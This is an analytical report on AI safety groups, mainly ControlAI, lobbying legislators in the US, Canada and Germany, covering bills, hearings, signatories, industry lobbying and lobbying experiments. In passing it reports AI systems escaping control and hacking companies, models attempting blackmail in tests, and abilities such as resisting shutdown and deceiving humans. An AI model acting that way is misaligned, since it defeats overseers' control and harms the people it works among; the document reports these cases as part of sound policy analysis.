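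The bill closest to what safety groups had asked for came from Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. It would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers including loss of control, much as Beall had recommended in 2025. In April, PauseAI US volunteers asked congressional offices to support it. In September, the two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Safety groups therefore have a documented part in promoting the bill, but Hawley and Blumenthal were already sponsoring it when the groups asked other members to back it.

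Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, thought the talk of AI wiping out humanity was overstated. He said that AI companies could regulate themselves and should slow down if they wanted to, but that a moratorium would make the US lose its lead over China. But a company that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, and OpenAI was asking for mandatory rules. Johnson's point about China is harder to answer, because an American law can't bind Chinese companies.

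Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator from North Carolina, disagreed with President Trump that the danger was a "hoax". But he wanted the industry to work out its own rules first, and Congress could then make some of them law. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, said no solution was ready for a vote yet, and that the Senate had little time and other priorities.

Some Democrats were unconvinced too. The top Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong, and that people who bring "extreme predictions" usually damage their own credibility. The same member supported a special committee on AI, partly so that their own staff wouldn't have to study the subject. This is a problem for campaigners who lead with the risk of extinction. García Martínez relies on famous signatories to make the warning credible, but this member trusted an insider less for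 giving it.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, had announced their own bill on 3 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. The two introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. It would do much more than forbid superintelligence:

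- **A pause:** Companies would have to stop developing advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules.
- **Approval:** They would then have to submit plans before developing a model and get permission before releasing it.
- **Removal of dangerous abilities:** The department would supervise the removal of abilities such as resisting shutdown, and the destruction of any superintelligence.
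- **Penalties:** People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".
- **Foreign policy:** The government would have to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

ControlAI had been asking Congress for a ban since 2025, but there is no documented link between its briefings and this bill. In the UK, by contrast, it openly drafted Sobel's bill. The announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, names no campaign group. It cites incidents in which AI from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta escaped control and hacked other companies, and the developers' earlier promises to stop if they couldn't operate safely. Coxon can't have prompted the bill, because he spoke out five days after the announcement.

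In mid-September Sanders held a closed briefing on AI for other members. The planned speakers were Geoffrey Hinton, the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, a safety group. Because a senator was hosting, they didn't need to win over each office by email. Sanders already wanted a ban, so any influence the briefing had would have been on his colleagues.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026) quotes a Google DeepMind engineer, speaking for himself, who thought the current path would most likely lead to an "existential catastrophe". Safety groups were less united. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but wanted "a more measured approach", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

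Other members preferred much weaker measures. On the day Sanders and Casar announced the ban, Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a bill for voluntary guidelines on using AI agents safely, Common Dreams reported. Outside Congress, ITIF's *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026) argued that a ban would give up medical breakthroughs, scientific progress and lower costs for families. Casar said he was also excited about medical breakthroughs and the bill wouldn't pause all AI.

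The China objection applies more strongly to this bill than to ControlAI's proposal, because the American pause would begin before any other country had agreed to one. Casar acknowledged that some people in the technology industry had raised this objection. He replied that no other industry sets its own safety limits, which is a good argument against self-regulation but doesn't address the objection about China.

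### Would it ban today's AI?

The main objection to the bill's wording is that it would outlaw systems already in use. Del Schlangen raised this objection in November in Reason, a libertarian magazine. The bill prohibits anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that has even one "superintelligence precursor characteristic". It lists six, including the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Schlangen points out that the sponsors say in their own press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can hack into computers, another characteristic on the list. The criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

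This objection is convincing. Another of the listed traits is the ability to deceive humans, and Clark told the House committee in 2025 that models from every major AI company attempted blackmail or something similar in tests. A court might read the traits more narrowly, since the bill describes them as ones that "could lead to" superintelligence. Some supporters would also be glad to see today's most advanced models withdrawn. But a member who thought the bill covered only future systems would be agreeing to withdraw current ones too.

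Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI repeatedly designs better AI. He thinks some Republicans might support it. He posted "Ban RSI" on X the day after METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because the company was using AI in its research. ControlAI faults testers like METR for relying on others to act, but the timing of Casar's post suggests he was responding to METR's estimate.

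The full ban has not become law. ABC News said it was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules, and it will lapse when that Congress ends in early January 2027. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that progressives also want Democratic presidential hopefuls to take up the issue, and Sanders said that candidates have "got to start talking about it now".

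## Repeating the campaign in Canada and Germany

ControlAI calls the UK its proof of concept, and says early results elsewhere show that its "playbook can be replicated across borders". Canada and Germany are better tests of this claim than the US, because both have parliamentary governments and ControlAI has just one employee in each. The Canadian campaign had a public result within a year, but the German one has achieved very little that outsiders can see.

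### One briefer in Ottawa

Samuel Buteau leads the work in Canada. According to ControlAI, he has more than ten years' experience as an AI researcher, some of it working directly with Bengio. The Canadian campaign is therefore a poor test of whether a newcomer could do the same job.

One ControlAI employee, Buteau, met 100 Canadian lawmakers in about nine months, according to lgonza and a co-author. According to ControlAI's page on Canada, the number was more than 120 in slightly over nine months. The total later passed 135, about three in ten of Canada's federal legislators. Buteau met 11 to 13 a month, at least three times as many as each UK adviser, but the UK advisers usually attended meetings in pairs and had to work out what to say from scratch.

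Outsiders can partly check these numbers, unlike those for the UK. Canadian law requires paid lobbyists to report arranged conversations with MPs and senators, with names and dates. *Samuel Buteau*, a page on the independent website Lobbied that copies those records, shows 114 communications in a year. ControlAI says Buteau briefed 34 lawmakers in February 2026. The page lists 27 people he contacted that month and three more dates without names, so the claim is plausible. The records can't confirm the overall total, because Buteau contacted some people more than once and one communication may have involved several people.

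They also don't show what he said. abramdemski, a researcher who talks to him regularly, writes that he always focuses on extinction and made a particular effort to stop one politician from conflating extinction with other issues. This is a friend's account, but it is consistent with the text that lawmakers later signed.

### The hearings

ControlAI says it has testified to four Canadian committees: the ethics and industry committees in the House of Commons, and the human rights committee and the transport and communications committee in the Senate. A fifth, the Senate social affairs committee, also studied AI.

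| Committee | Subject of its AI study | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| Commons ethics | The challenges AI poses, and its regulation | Ordered 17 September 2025 |
| Commons industry | AI in Canada's strategic industries | Ordered 22 September 2025; hearings from 9 March to 16 June 2026 |
| Senate social affairs | The impact of AI in Canada, including privacy and safety | Ordered 2 October 2025 |
| Senate human rights | Human rights, economic security and the right to work | Studied February to May 2026 |

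On 1 December 2025 Canada's House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics heard from Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour. The transcript, *Evidence* (2025), lists both as executives of Conjecture, a safety research firm. Leahy told members he also advised ControlAI, and Alfour said he had helped found it. They made much the same case as a British briefing, citing the 2023 statement and Amodei's 3% figure and describing AI as "grown, not built".

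Leahy asked Canada to publicly recognise superintelligence as an extinction risk, start negotiating an international ban, and prevent its development on Canadian soil. Gabriel Hardy, a Conservative, asked whether other countries would take the lead if Canada slowed down. The chair gave Alfour 20 seconds to answer and then cut him off.

Alfour's opening statement had contained most of an answer. He said that no country should act against its own interests or on blind trust. He argued that a country loses nothing by banning superintelligence at home, because it couldn't control the system anyway. But computing power and hacking tools are useful as well as dangerous, so a country should restrict them only if others do too. This is a better reply to the China objection than an appeal to Cold War treaties, but it works only for someone who already accepts that nobody could control a superintelligence,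 and Hardy's question assumed that the winner of the race would benefit.

Linda Lapointe, a Liberal, asked how important it was to have public bodies such as the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which tests advanced systems. Alfour replied that the tests had already produced worrying results and that governments now had to act on them. Lapointe called the testimony "very disturbing" and asked whether global rules would lead to better outcomes.

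In January the committee heard from Wyatt Tessari L'Allié of AI Governance and Safety Canada, a separate non-profit. He wanted AI to be a cabinet-level priority, and asked Canada to prepare a treaty that the US and China might sign once a crisis left them no alternative. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics' *Evidence* (2026) shows how differently four members took this:

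- **Michael Barrett**, a Conservative, asked how to avoid policies driven by fear, and suggested dealing first with deepfakes and chatbots that encourage suicide.
- **Abdelhaq Sari**, a Liberal, compared AI to electricity and worried about dependence on foreign technology.
- **Luc Thériault**, of the Bloc Québécois, asked whether defensive measures were a losing strategy, and whether countries would eventually have to stop anyone from building systems stronger than their defences.
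- **Michael Cooper**, a Conservative, asked about the harm chatbots do to teenagers.

Only Thériault followed the argument to a ban. Five months later his party endorsed one.

### Did the briefings lead to the hearings?

ControlAI writes that its work "led to a series of hearings on AI risk and superintelligence" in Canada, but the parliamentary record supports a more modest claim. ControlAI had been briefing Canadian lawmakers for about two months when the two Commons committees ordered their studies in September 2025. By January 2026, it had briefed only about 50 lawmakers in Canada and Germany combined, so it can't have met many Canadian MPs by September.

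The studies were also much broader than superintelligence. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology was studying the opportunities, risks and regulation of AI in strategic industries, and it held its first hearing more than five months after ordering the study (*Evidence*, 2026). Canada had appointed its first AI minister in May 2025, so committees had good reason to take up the subject without a campaigner's prompting. AI Governance and Safety Canada had been sending the government recommendations since 2022.

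Senators also heard warnings from other sources. In October 2025, the Standing Senate Committee on Social Affairs, Science and Technology received an order to study AI. ControlAI doesn't list this committee among those it addressed. The committee heard from Hinton in person the following February, according to a Senate of Canada transcript.

The briefings more plausibly affected who testified. Besides its own people, ControlAI lists as witnesses MIRI's Malo Bourgon, Max Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, and David Krueger, a machine learning professor in Montreal. Committee members propose witnesses, and one who had met Buteau may well have proposed some of these people. ControlAI could be right if "hearings" means the sessions where they spoke, but the dates are evidence against its claim if the word means the inquiries.

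Hearings can also lead to briefings. According to the lobbying records, Buteau contacted Lapointe and Sari on 10 February, after both had questioned witnesses about advanced AI. He may have spoken to them before, but a member's public questions give an advocate an easy reason to get in touch.

### What the committees concluded

The Senate human rights committee has published its report, which emphasises vulnerable groups and the right to work, as did the committee's terms of reference (Standing Senate Committee on Human Rights, *Evidence*, 2026). The report, the Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, finds the net effect on jobs inconclusive but warns that AI may reduce entry-level work for young people and deepen existing inequalities. It also criticises workplace surveillance and the lack of meaningful accountability. ControlAI testified to the committee and sent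 it written evidence, but the main findings are about nearer-term harms.

In April 2026, Leahy made the extinction argument directly to the transport and communications committee, telling members that uncontrollable superintelligence posed a massive national and international security risk, according to the Senate of Canada transcript. The Commons industry committee finished its hearings in June and expected to report in the autumn. Giuliani, a volunteer for the disarmament group Mines Action Canada, lists defence systems, autonomous weapons and public trust among the topics the committee covered.

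By December 2026, Canadian MPs had so many AI studies under way that some wanted a permanent AI committee. *MPs consider creating House committee on AI as tech dominates Parliament's agenda* (Legree, 2026) reports interest from several parties. Campaigners would have fewer members to persuade on such a committee, but it would spend more of its time on AI.

### A stronger statement than the British one

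In early June 2026 ControlAI launched a Canadian campaign statement. It asks for much more than the UK version:

| | UK statement | Canadian statement |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of superintelligence | None | AI that can compromise national security by itself, escape human oversight and upend international stability |
| Extinction | Experts say that reducing the risk should be a priority | Experts warn that the risk is "on par with nuclear war" |
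| Request | Binding regulation of the most powerful AI | An international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence |

Anyone who signs the ControlAI text is therefore asking for a ban, unlike UK signatories, and is also saying in their own name that superintelligent AI is not benign. The claim about extinction is still attributed to the experts, but the Canadian text overstates it, because the 2023 statement didn't say that AI was as great a risk as nuclear war.

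The statement is easier to sign than it looks because of how it defines superintelligence. Someone who thinks developers could build a superintelligence and keep it under control can still support a ban on systems that escape oversight. ControlAI says that NC12, the British shutdown amendment, described superintelligent AI in the same words. lgonza and the co-author say ControlAI helped draft that amendment.

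The text also leaves out the most immediate of Leahy's three requests. It calls for protection from superintelligence developed "at home and abroad", but the only action it specifies is negotiation, so an MP can sign it without supporting any Canadian law.

### Who signed in Canada

abramdemski counted 33 politicians at the launch. ControlAI's page had only 13 entries, because Martin Champoux signed on behalf of all the Bloc Québécois MPs. The Bloc, which runs candidates only in Quebec, won 22 seats in 2025. One of those MPs, Simon-Pierre Savard-Tremblay, now sits as an independent and signed separately. That leaves 21 Bloc MPs, who together with the 12 other signatories make 33.

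Nearly two-thirds of the support came through one party. The other 12 were three Liberals, four Conservatives, Savard-Tremblay and four senators. The governing Liberals won 169 seats in 2025 and the Conservatives won 144, so very few MPs from either party signed. Two of the three Liberals, Jonathan Wilkinson and Steven Guilbeault, are former environment ministers, which fits García Martínez's impression that people who have worked on climate change are more receptive.

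The lobbying records show that Buteau had contacted at least nine of the 12 before June, some of them twice. These records are better evidence that briefings lead to signatures than anything ControlAI has published for the UK, because a third party holds the names and dates. AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* has a later list with three more senators. Buteau had contacted one of them, Paulette Senior, on 4 June.

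The campaign briefed about 120 Canadian lawmakers and has 33 signatories, or 28 for every 100 lawmakers briefed. But the 33 include the Bloc's MPs, whether or not they had met Buteau. Without them, the figure is 10 for every 100, compared with about one in two in the UK. The Canadian campaign was new, and some of those briefed may sign later. Still, the UK campaign had reached one in three by May 2025, so the stronger request probably explains part of the gap.

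A fairer comparison is the British letter of September 2026, which also asked for a ban. About 5% of the UK Parliament signed it. The Canadian statement had the support of about 7% of Canada's Parliament at its launch, or under 3% without the Bloc Québécois. It launched earlier than the British letter, before the alarming news of the summer of 2026.

The Canadian government has taken a milder position that falls far short of prohibition. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that in September Canada joined a statement by 20 countries at the UN asking for stronger oversight, while the US rejected any push to regulate. The government also had other reasons to speak up. *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (The Canadian Press, 2026) describes a heated global debate set off by warnings about AI earlier that month, with the heads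 of some of the biggest AI companies asking for action.

### Germany

ControlAI has not published a separate count of German briefings. In March 2026 it said it had briefed over 100 lawmakers in Canada and Germany together, up from about 50 two months earlier. Buteau had reached at least 100 in Canada alone within a month or two of that, so the German share was probably small.

In April 2026 the German campaign page had one supporter, Matthias David Mieves, a Social Democrat in the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament. The page was plainly unfinished. ControlAI had copied the Canadian text and changed "Canadians" to "Germans", but the last sentence still said that Canada should negotiate the ban. The page also invited members of Britain's House of Lords to sign. One signature on such a page is little evidence of how German politicians respond to the request, and a response rate can't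 be calculated without knowing how many of them heard it.

Groups that lobby the Bundestag have to describe their aims in a public register. In its first entry, *Sichere KI-Entwicklung* ("safe AI development"; Lobbyregister, 2026), ControlAI gave its goal as reducing the risks of powerful AI through safety standards and oversight, without mentioning superintelligence or a ban. ControlAI replaced this entry the same afternoon, so the text may have been a placeholder. Nine days later, in *Internationales Abkommen für eine sichere und kontrollierbare Entwicklung fortgeschrittener KI-Systeme* (Lobbyregister, 2026), PauseAI's German branch explicitly asked for a ban on superintelligence under international law. States would lift the ban only with broad scientific agreement and strong public approval. An international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would approve training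 runs.

German politicians had already discussed AI that acts against its makers' wishes. In July 2025, six months before ControlAI registered, the government answered written questions on the subject from the AfD, a far-right party, in *Risiken durch autonomes Verhalten von KI-Systemen* (Bundesregierung, 2025). The AfD's questions could make ControlAI's work harder, since the other parties refuse to cooperate with the AfD and may not want to take up a subject it has raised.

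### What makes a country easier or harder

Party discipline can help a campaign, as in Canada, where one party's decision brought in 21 names that would have taken months to collect one at a time. But it also makes it riskier for a member of a governing party to ask for something the government hasn't adopted. German coalition partners normally agree not to vote against each other. A bill introduced by Bundestag members needs the backing of a parliamentary group or 5% of the members, so Mieves couldn't introduce one by himself as Sobel did. A campaign in Germany would probably do better to persuade each party's few specialists on digital policy than to collect individual signatures.

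The size of a legislature matters mainly because larger ones take more briefings to cover. The 135 briefings that covered three in ten Canadian legislators would reach about a fifth of the Bundestag's 630 members and fewer than one in ten of the UK's national and devolved legislators.

Canadian committees choose many of their own subjects, question witnesses in public, and can require a government response to their reports. A small group can therefore put its views on the record without collecting signatures. Bundestag committees spend most of their time on bills that the full chamber sends them, and usually meet in private.

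Existing EU law gives German legislators a reason to wait. According to a Bundestag paper, the EU AI Act has been in force since August 2024, although Germany still had to set up its own supervision. The Act already requires developers of the most powerful general models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission enforces that requirement, so a German legislator can reasonably say that the EU should handle the matter. But the Act doesn't ban superintelligence, and Germany could still seek a treaty. Canada has no comparable law, because the last bill proposing one lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025.

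None of the companies with the most advanced models has its headquarters in Canada or Germany, whereas Google DeepMind is in London. A ban would therefore threaten fewer jobs and less tax revenue in either country than in the UK, but neither could stop much of the dangerous work by acting at home. Hinton and Bengio are based in Canada, which makes their warnings harder to dismiss there as foreign alarm. Some Canadian politicians, like Sari, want more Canadian AI so that the country depends less on the US. They could support a treaty against superintelligence and still resist limits on the data centres and general-purpose models that might lead to it.

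## Industry lobbying and criticism of the safety groups

The politicians whom safety groups brief also hear from companies that sell AI, and in the UK those companies meet ministers far more often than the safety groups do. lgonza and a co-author reviewed UK government records of ministers' meetings from October 2024 to December 2025 and found at least 530 meetings about AI with companies or other supporters of the technology, and about one with ControlAI.

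### Ministers and backbenchers

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy, held 314 of the industry meetings, or about five a week. It held none with ControlAI. lgonza and the co-author count 8.7 industry voices there for each voice from outside industry. Google, including its AI lab DeepMind, had 37 meetings with the department, while everyone outside industry had 28 in total.

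These numbers don't quite match, though industry dominated on either figure. If outsiders had 28 meetings, a ratio of 8.7 to 1 implies about 244 industry meetings, while 314 would make the ratio about 11 to 1. The two writers may have counted meetings in one place and attendees in another.

The comparison with ControlAI is less informative, as the writers acknowledge. ControlAI concentrates on backbench MPs and peers, so most of its roughly 160 UK meetings could not appear in records that cover only ministers. Companies concentrate on ministers but also lobby backbenchers, and nobody can count those meetings because they are undisclosed.

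A company that meets a minister may want to discuss a data centre or a government contract rather than argue against regulation. But the count leaves out special advisers, informal contacts and most of the work of companies' own lobbyists. Twelve AI organisations also hired outside lobbying firms, and Amazon, Meta and Microsoft used three each.

The imbalance still matters because ministers decide whether the government introduces a law. ControlAI relies on backbenchers to put pressure on ministers, who hear from the companies directly several times a week.

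### Company lobbyists in Washington

American companies have to report what they spend on federal lobbying. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, an analysis by the government watchdog POGO, puts the total for OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million from July to September 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any big technology firm, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

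The two leading AI labs started from a much lower level of lobbying spending than the older companies. *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, digi.no's Norwegian summary of Financial Times reporting, says that Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, and OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million. Google spent about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, about the same as in earlier years.

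In 2024 Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon had 299 federal lobbyists between them, according to a count by Green-Lowe that García Martínez quotes. Amazon had 126 and OpenAI 18. Green-Lowe's own organization, the Center for AI Policy, had two. But a company like Amazon also lobbies on taxes, competition and labour law, so only some of the 299 would have spent much time on AI.

The companies also disagree about regulation. Anthropic outspent OpenAI on lobbying in the first half of the year and is the main corporate backer of an election campaign for stricter rules. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI Action, was wrong to tell POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability".

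### Election money

Companies and their investors can also influence legislators through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited amounts supporting or opposing candidates if they don't coordinate with the candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) estimates that AI developers, executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs and related groups by late September.

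Earlier in the year, García Martínez warned that Silicon Valley was mobilising up to $200 million to unseat politicians it considered unhelpful. Spending on congressional races was much lower. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives a total of $79 million across 68 seats, while Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, uses a different tracker and gets $72.3 million. In Gage's breakdown, committees that want stricter rules or oppose the industry outspent those that favour light regulation by $44.4 million to $27.9 million.

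| Network | Main funders | Aim | Result in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Anna Brockman ($25 million) | Light national rules that override state laws | Lost all three competitive races that Gage lists; won mostly safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic ($40 million to its non-profit arm) | Binding rules for the most advanced AI | Its Democrats won; four of the five Republicans Gage names lost |
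| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Technology workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | Make AI industry money a political liability | All 11 targets lost |

The 11 targets were really 10 people, because both groups opposed Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio.

Leading the Future's largest general election expense was the $4.8 million it spent supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". The largest fight over AI had been in June, in a Democratic primary for a House seat in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

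Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and most of the losing candidates the AI industry backed were Republicans, so their defeats don't necessarily show that voters punished the industry. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, argues that AI didn't decide most people's votes, except in some local contests. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, are equally cautious, although they write for the Center for AI Safety and would have reason to claim a victory. They note that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but more said this about issues such as corruption and the cost of living.

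The cryptocurrency industry had similar results. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that the industry's main super PAC lost three of the four competitive general election races it entered. A national swing to the Democrats would explain both industries' losses better than anger about AI.

These committees affect briefings because a legislator may believe the briefer and still be afraid to say so. Jacob Eliosoff, an investor who gave money to candidates open to regulation, worried that politicians would "feel like they can't say anything" if a rich and ruthless group might go after them (quoted in Curi, 2026, *AI safety money floods into political races*). Politicians have less reason to fear this after November, and Sam Altman himself said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. But a state legislator thinking of running for Congress may still remember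 what Leading the Future spent against Bores.

### Who pays for the safety groups

President Trump's allies attack the safety groups for their links to Anthropic and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and time. Curi reports that these attacks grew in September 2026. Politico had already reported in 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying for AI advisers in congressional offices and federal agencies. Open Philanthropy's critics saw this as a billionaire buying influence over AI policy.

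Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It has funded AI safety groups for years and has close ties to AI executives, especially at Anthropic. Defenders of the groups say that reporters treat company lobbying as normal and philanthropy as sinister, even though a philanthropist usually has less to gain from a law than a company does. The complaint is fair, though the ties to Anthropic weaken it.

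Some of the money does come from many donors. Guardrails Alliance has raised $11.7 million, partly from employees of AI companies. But that money is for elections, and campaigning against candidates is different from briefing legislators on AI.

The closure of the Center for AI Policy supports the charge that a few donors have too much influence. It closed after a handful of funders turned it down, so those funders effectively decided that Congress would stop hearing from it. But Open Philanthropy was among them, which counts against the idea that one donor directs all the groups. ControlAI has also publicly called Open Philanthropy's strategy undemocratic, and it wants to stop Anthropic from building superintelligence.

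It is unclear who funds ControlAI. Its American arm, as a 501(c)(4), doesn't have to name its donors publicly, and neither does a British non-profit company. Miotti and colleagues say they want to raise about $50 million a year. ControlAI had fewer than 15 employees in 2025. Even if all of them had earned $160,000, the highest salary in its later American job advertisement, its wage bill would have been under $2.4 million. Very few donors could pay for growth on that scale, so their identities will matter more if the plan succeeds. ControlAI asks legislators to put their names on a public list, and it could reasonably publish the names of its largest donors too.

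### Extinction and present harms

In March 2023 the researchers Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell made the best-known argument that talk of catastrophe is a distraction. They were responding to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that called for a pause in training the most powerful models. They argued that AI companies were already exploiting workers, taking people's data and concentrating power, and that regulators should address these harms instead of imagined future minds. Some legislators, such as Michael Barrett in Canada, have said something similar.

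ControlAI's leaders count time spent on AI issues other than superintelligence as a failure, so the group can't answer critics by saying it works on both. It could still argue that concern about one issue can help with work on the other, since García Martínez says deepfakes made some parliamentarians want to understand AI better.

Experiments support her view, at least for the public. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, showed different messages about AI to more than 10,000 people in the US and the UK. Messages about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about harms such as bias and misinformation.

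Unlike the public, legislators have to divide a limited number of hours among issues, and a committee that spends a morning on superintelligence can't spend it on deepfakes. So far, though, there is little sign that extinction risk dominates their work on AI. POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress, about half of them meant to reduce harms from the technology. Canada's Senate human rights committee heard from ControlAI and still reported mainly on nearer-term harms. The criticism that extinction risk crowds out other harms could become stronger if a legislature ever spent serious time on a ban, but at present it overestimates how much attention the safety groups have won.

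### Large companies and small ones

According to Gage, Leading the Future's backers believe that regulation entrenches the companies already ahead. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, directed this charge at Anthropic, accusing it of using fear to get rules that would hurt start-ups. Some parliamentarians raise a milder suspicion in briefings, that company heads exaggerate the danger to attract investors.

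The charge that regulation would entrench large AI companies makes economic sense. A company with thousands of employees can pay for audits and lawyers that a start-up can't afford, so a safety law may protect it from competition even if everyone who proposed the law was sincere. Andreessen and Horowitz invest in start-ups and have an obvious interest in making this argument. OpenAI's president funds the same campaign, which is stranger because OpenAI is one of the companies that regulation would supposedly entrench.

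Safety groups usually answer that their rules would apply only to the most powerful systems. Under ControlAI's licensing plan, most small companies would never need a licence to train a model, because training above the plan's threshold costs millions of dollars. But many of the application builders that the plan would also license could be small, so the critics have a good point about that part of it.

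Critics have a weaker case against a ban on superintelligence. Only the richest companies can afford to try to build it, so they would lose the most from a ban. A ban might still help them by making it harder for a newcomer to overtake them with a much better model.

Some companies now ask for safety laws themselves. On 9 September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, set out a plan to lobby Congress for mandatory national safety requirements, as LaCasse reports. OpenAI would also support some state laws, agree on standards with other labs and work for global standards "even if that means slowing the advancement of model capabilities". But OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had funded a network that wants to override state laws. He later withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's employees objected.

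Lehane's request is evidence that a leading company now accepts some regulation, but not that the regulation would be good. A legislator should check who would have to comply, who would write the standards, and whether the company would have to do anything it doesn't already do. Lehane's plan falls well short of what ControlAI wants, since it would let OpenAI keep building more capable models.

### Hearing one side

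Safety groups complain the most that politicians hear only one side. Steinhauser says this of Congress, and lgonza and the co-author say it of British ministers. The same complaint applies to the safety groups' own briefings, where no opponent is present. The reader of García Martínez's first article came close to making this point when they worried that other lobbyists could win officials over just as quickly.

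Legislators already hear plenty from industry, but mostly about growth, jobs and competition with China, so industry lobbying does little to balance the safety groups' briefings. A member could meet both Google and ControlAI and still not hear from anyone who had studied the argument about extinction and rejected it. The companies may even agree with ControlAI about the danger, since several of their leaders signed the 2023 statement.

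García Martínez readily admits what she doesn't know, which helps. But a busy staffer would have little chance to catch a mistake like the one in Torres's notes about what experts believe.

Many legislators eventually hear the other side, often from each other, as peers did in the Lords debate on a moratorium. But most members who were briefed didn't attend that debate. Briefers could easily end each meeting by giving the member the name of a well-informed sceptic.

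## What field experiments on lobbying show

About half of the parliamentarians ControlAI briefed later signed its statement, but nobody knows how many would have signed without a briefing. They had all agreed to spend time hearing about AI, and ControlAI has no similar group that it deliberately did not brief. In other campaigns, political scientists have avoided this problem by persuading advocates to choose at random which legislators to lobby.

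If a group lobbies only legislators who already like it, they will support its bills more often than their colleagues do, even if the lobbying achieves nothing. Kalla and Broockman's *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials* describes this mistake and its opposite. If donors give mainly to waverers, they may win many of them over and still seem to have failed, because firm allies who got no money support them even more. When researchers use a coin flip to choose whom to lobby, friends and waverers are split about evenly between the lobbied group and the rest. Any later difference between the groups then comes from the lobbying or from luck, and researchers can calculate how big a difference luck usually makes. They have to count everyone chosen for lobbying, including those who refused a meeting, or self-selection will bias the comparison again.

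### Who gets a meeting

Kalla and Broockman ran their experiment in the summer of 2013 with CREDO Action, a liberal American group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical. CREDO emailed 191 House members from one party who had not yet co-sponsored the bill. Each email asked for a half-hour meeting with about a dozen local people who had all donated to political campaigns. CREDO described them as donors in a random third of the emails, and in the rest it called them constituents and didn't mention donations.

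About half of the offices in each group offered a meeting with someone. But the people described as donors met the member or the chief of staff in 8 of 64 offices (12.5%), compared with 3 of 127 (2.4%) for the others. A gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The evidence is weaker for meetings with the members themselves.

The trial also gives a benchmark for cold outreach. Half the offices agreed to a meeting, although CREDO sent each no more than two emails and never phoned to ask for one. However, CREDO was asking on behalf of the member's own constituents, which ControlAI's staff usually can't do. *Experiments in Advocacy* (Magee 2020), a review by the head of an education campaign group, describes two laboratory studies in which congressional staff drew up mock schedules. The staff favoured constituents but gave no significant advantage to people connected with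 a political action committee.

Kalla and Broockman couldn't tell whether the meetings changed anyone's position. Only nine members co-sponsored the bill during the study, the same share in both groups, and several of those members' offices had never answered CREDO's emails.

### Messages from constituents

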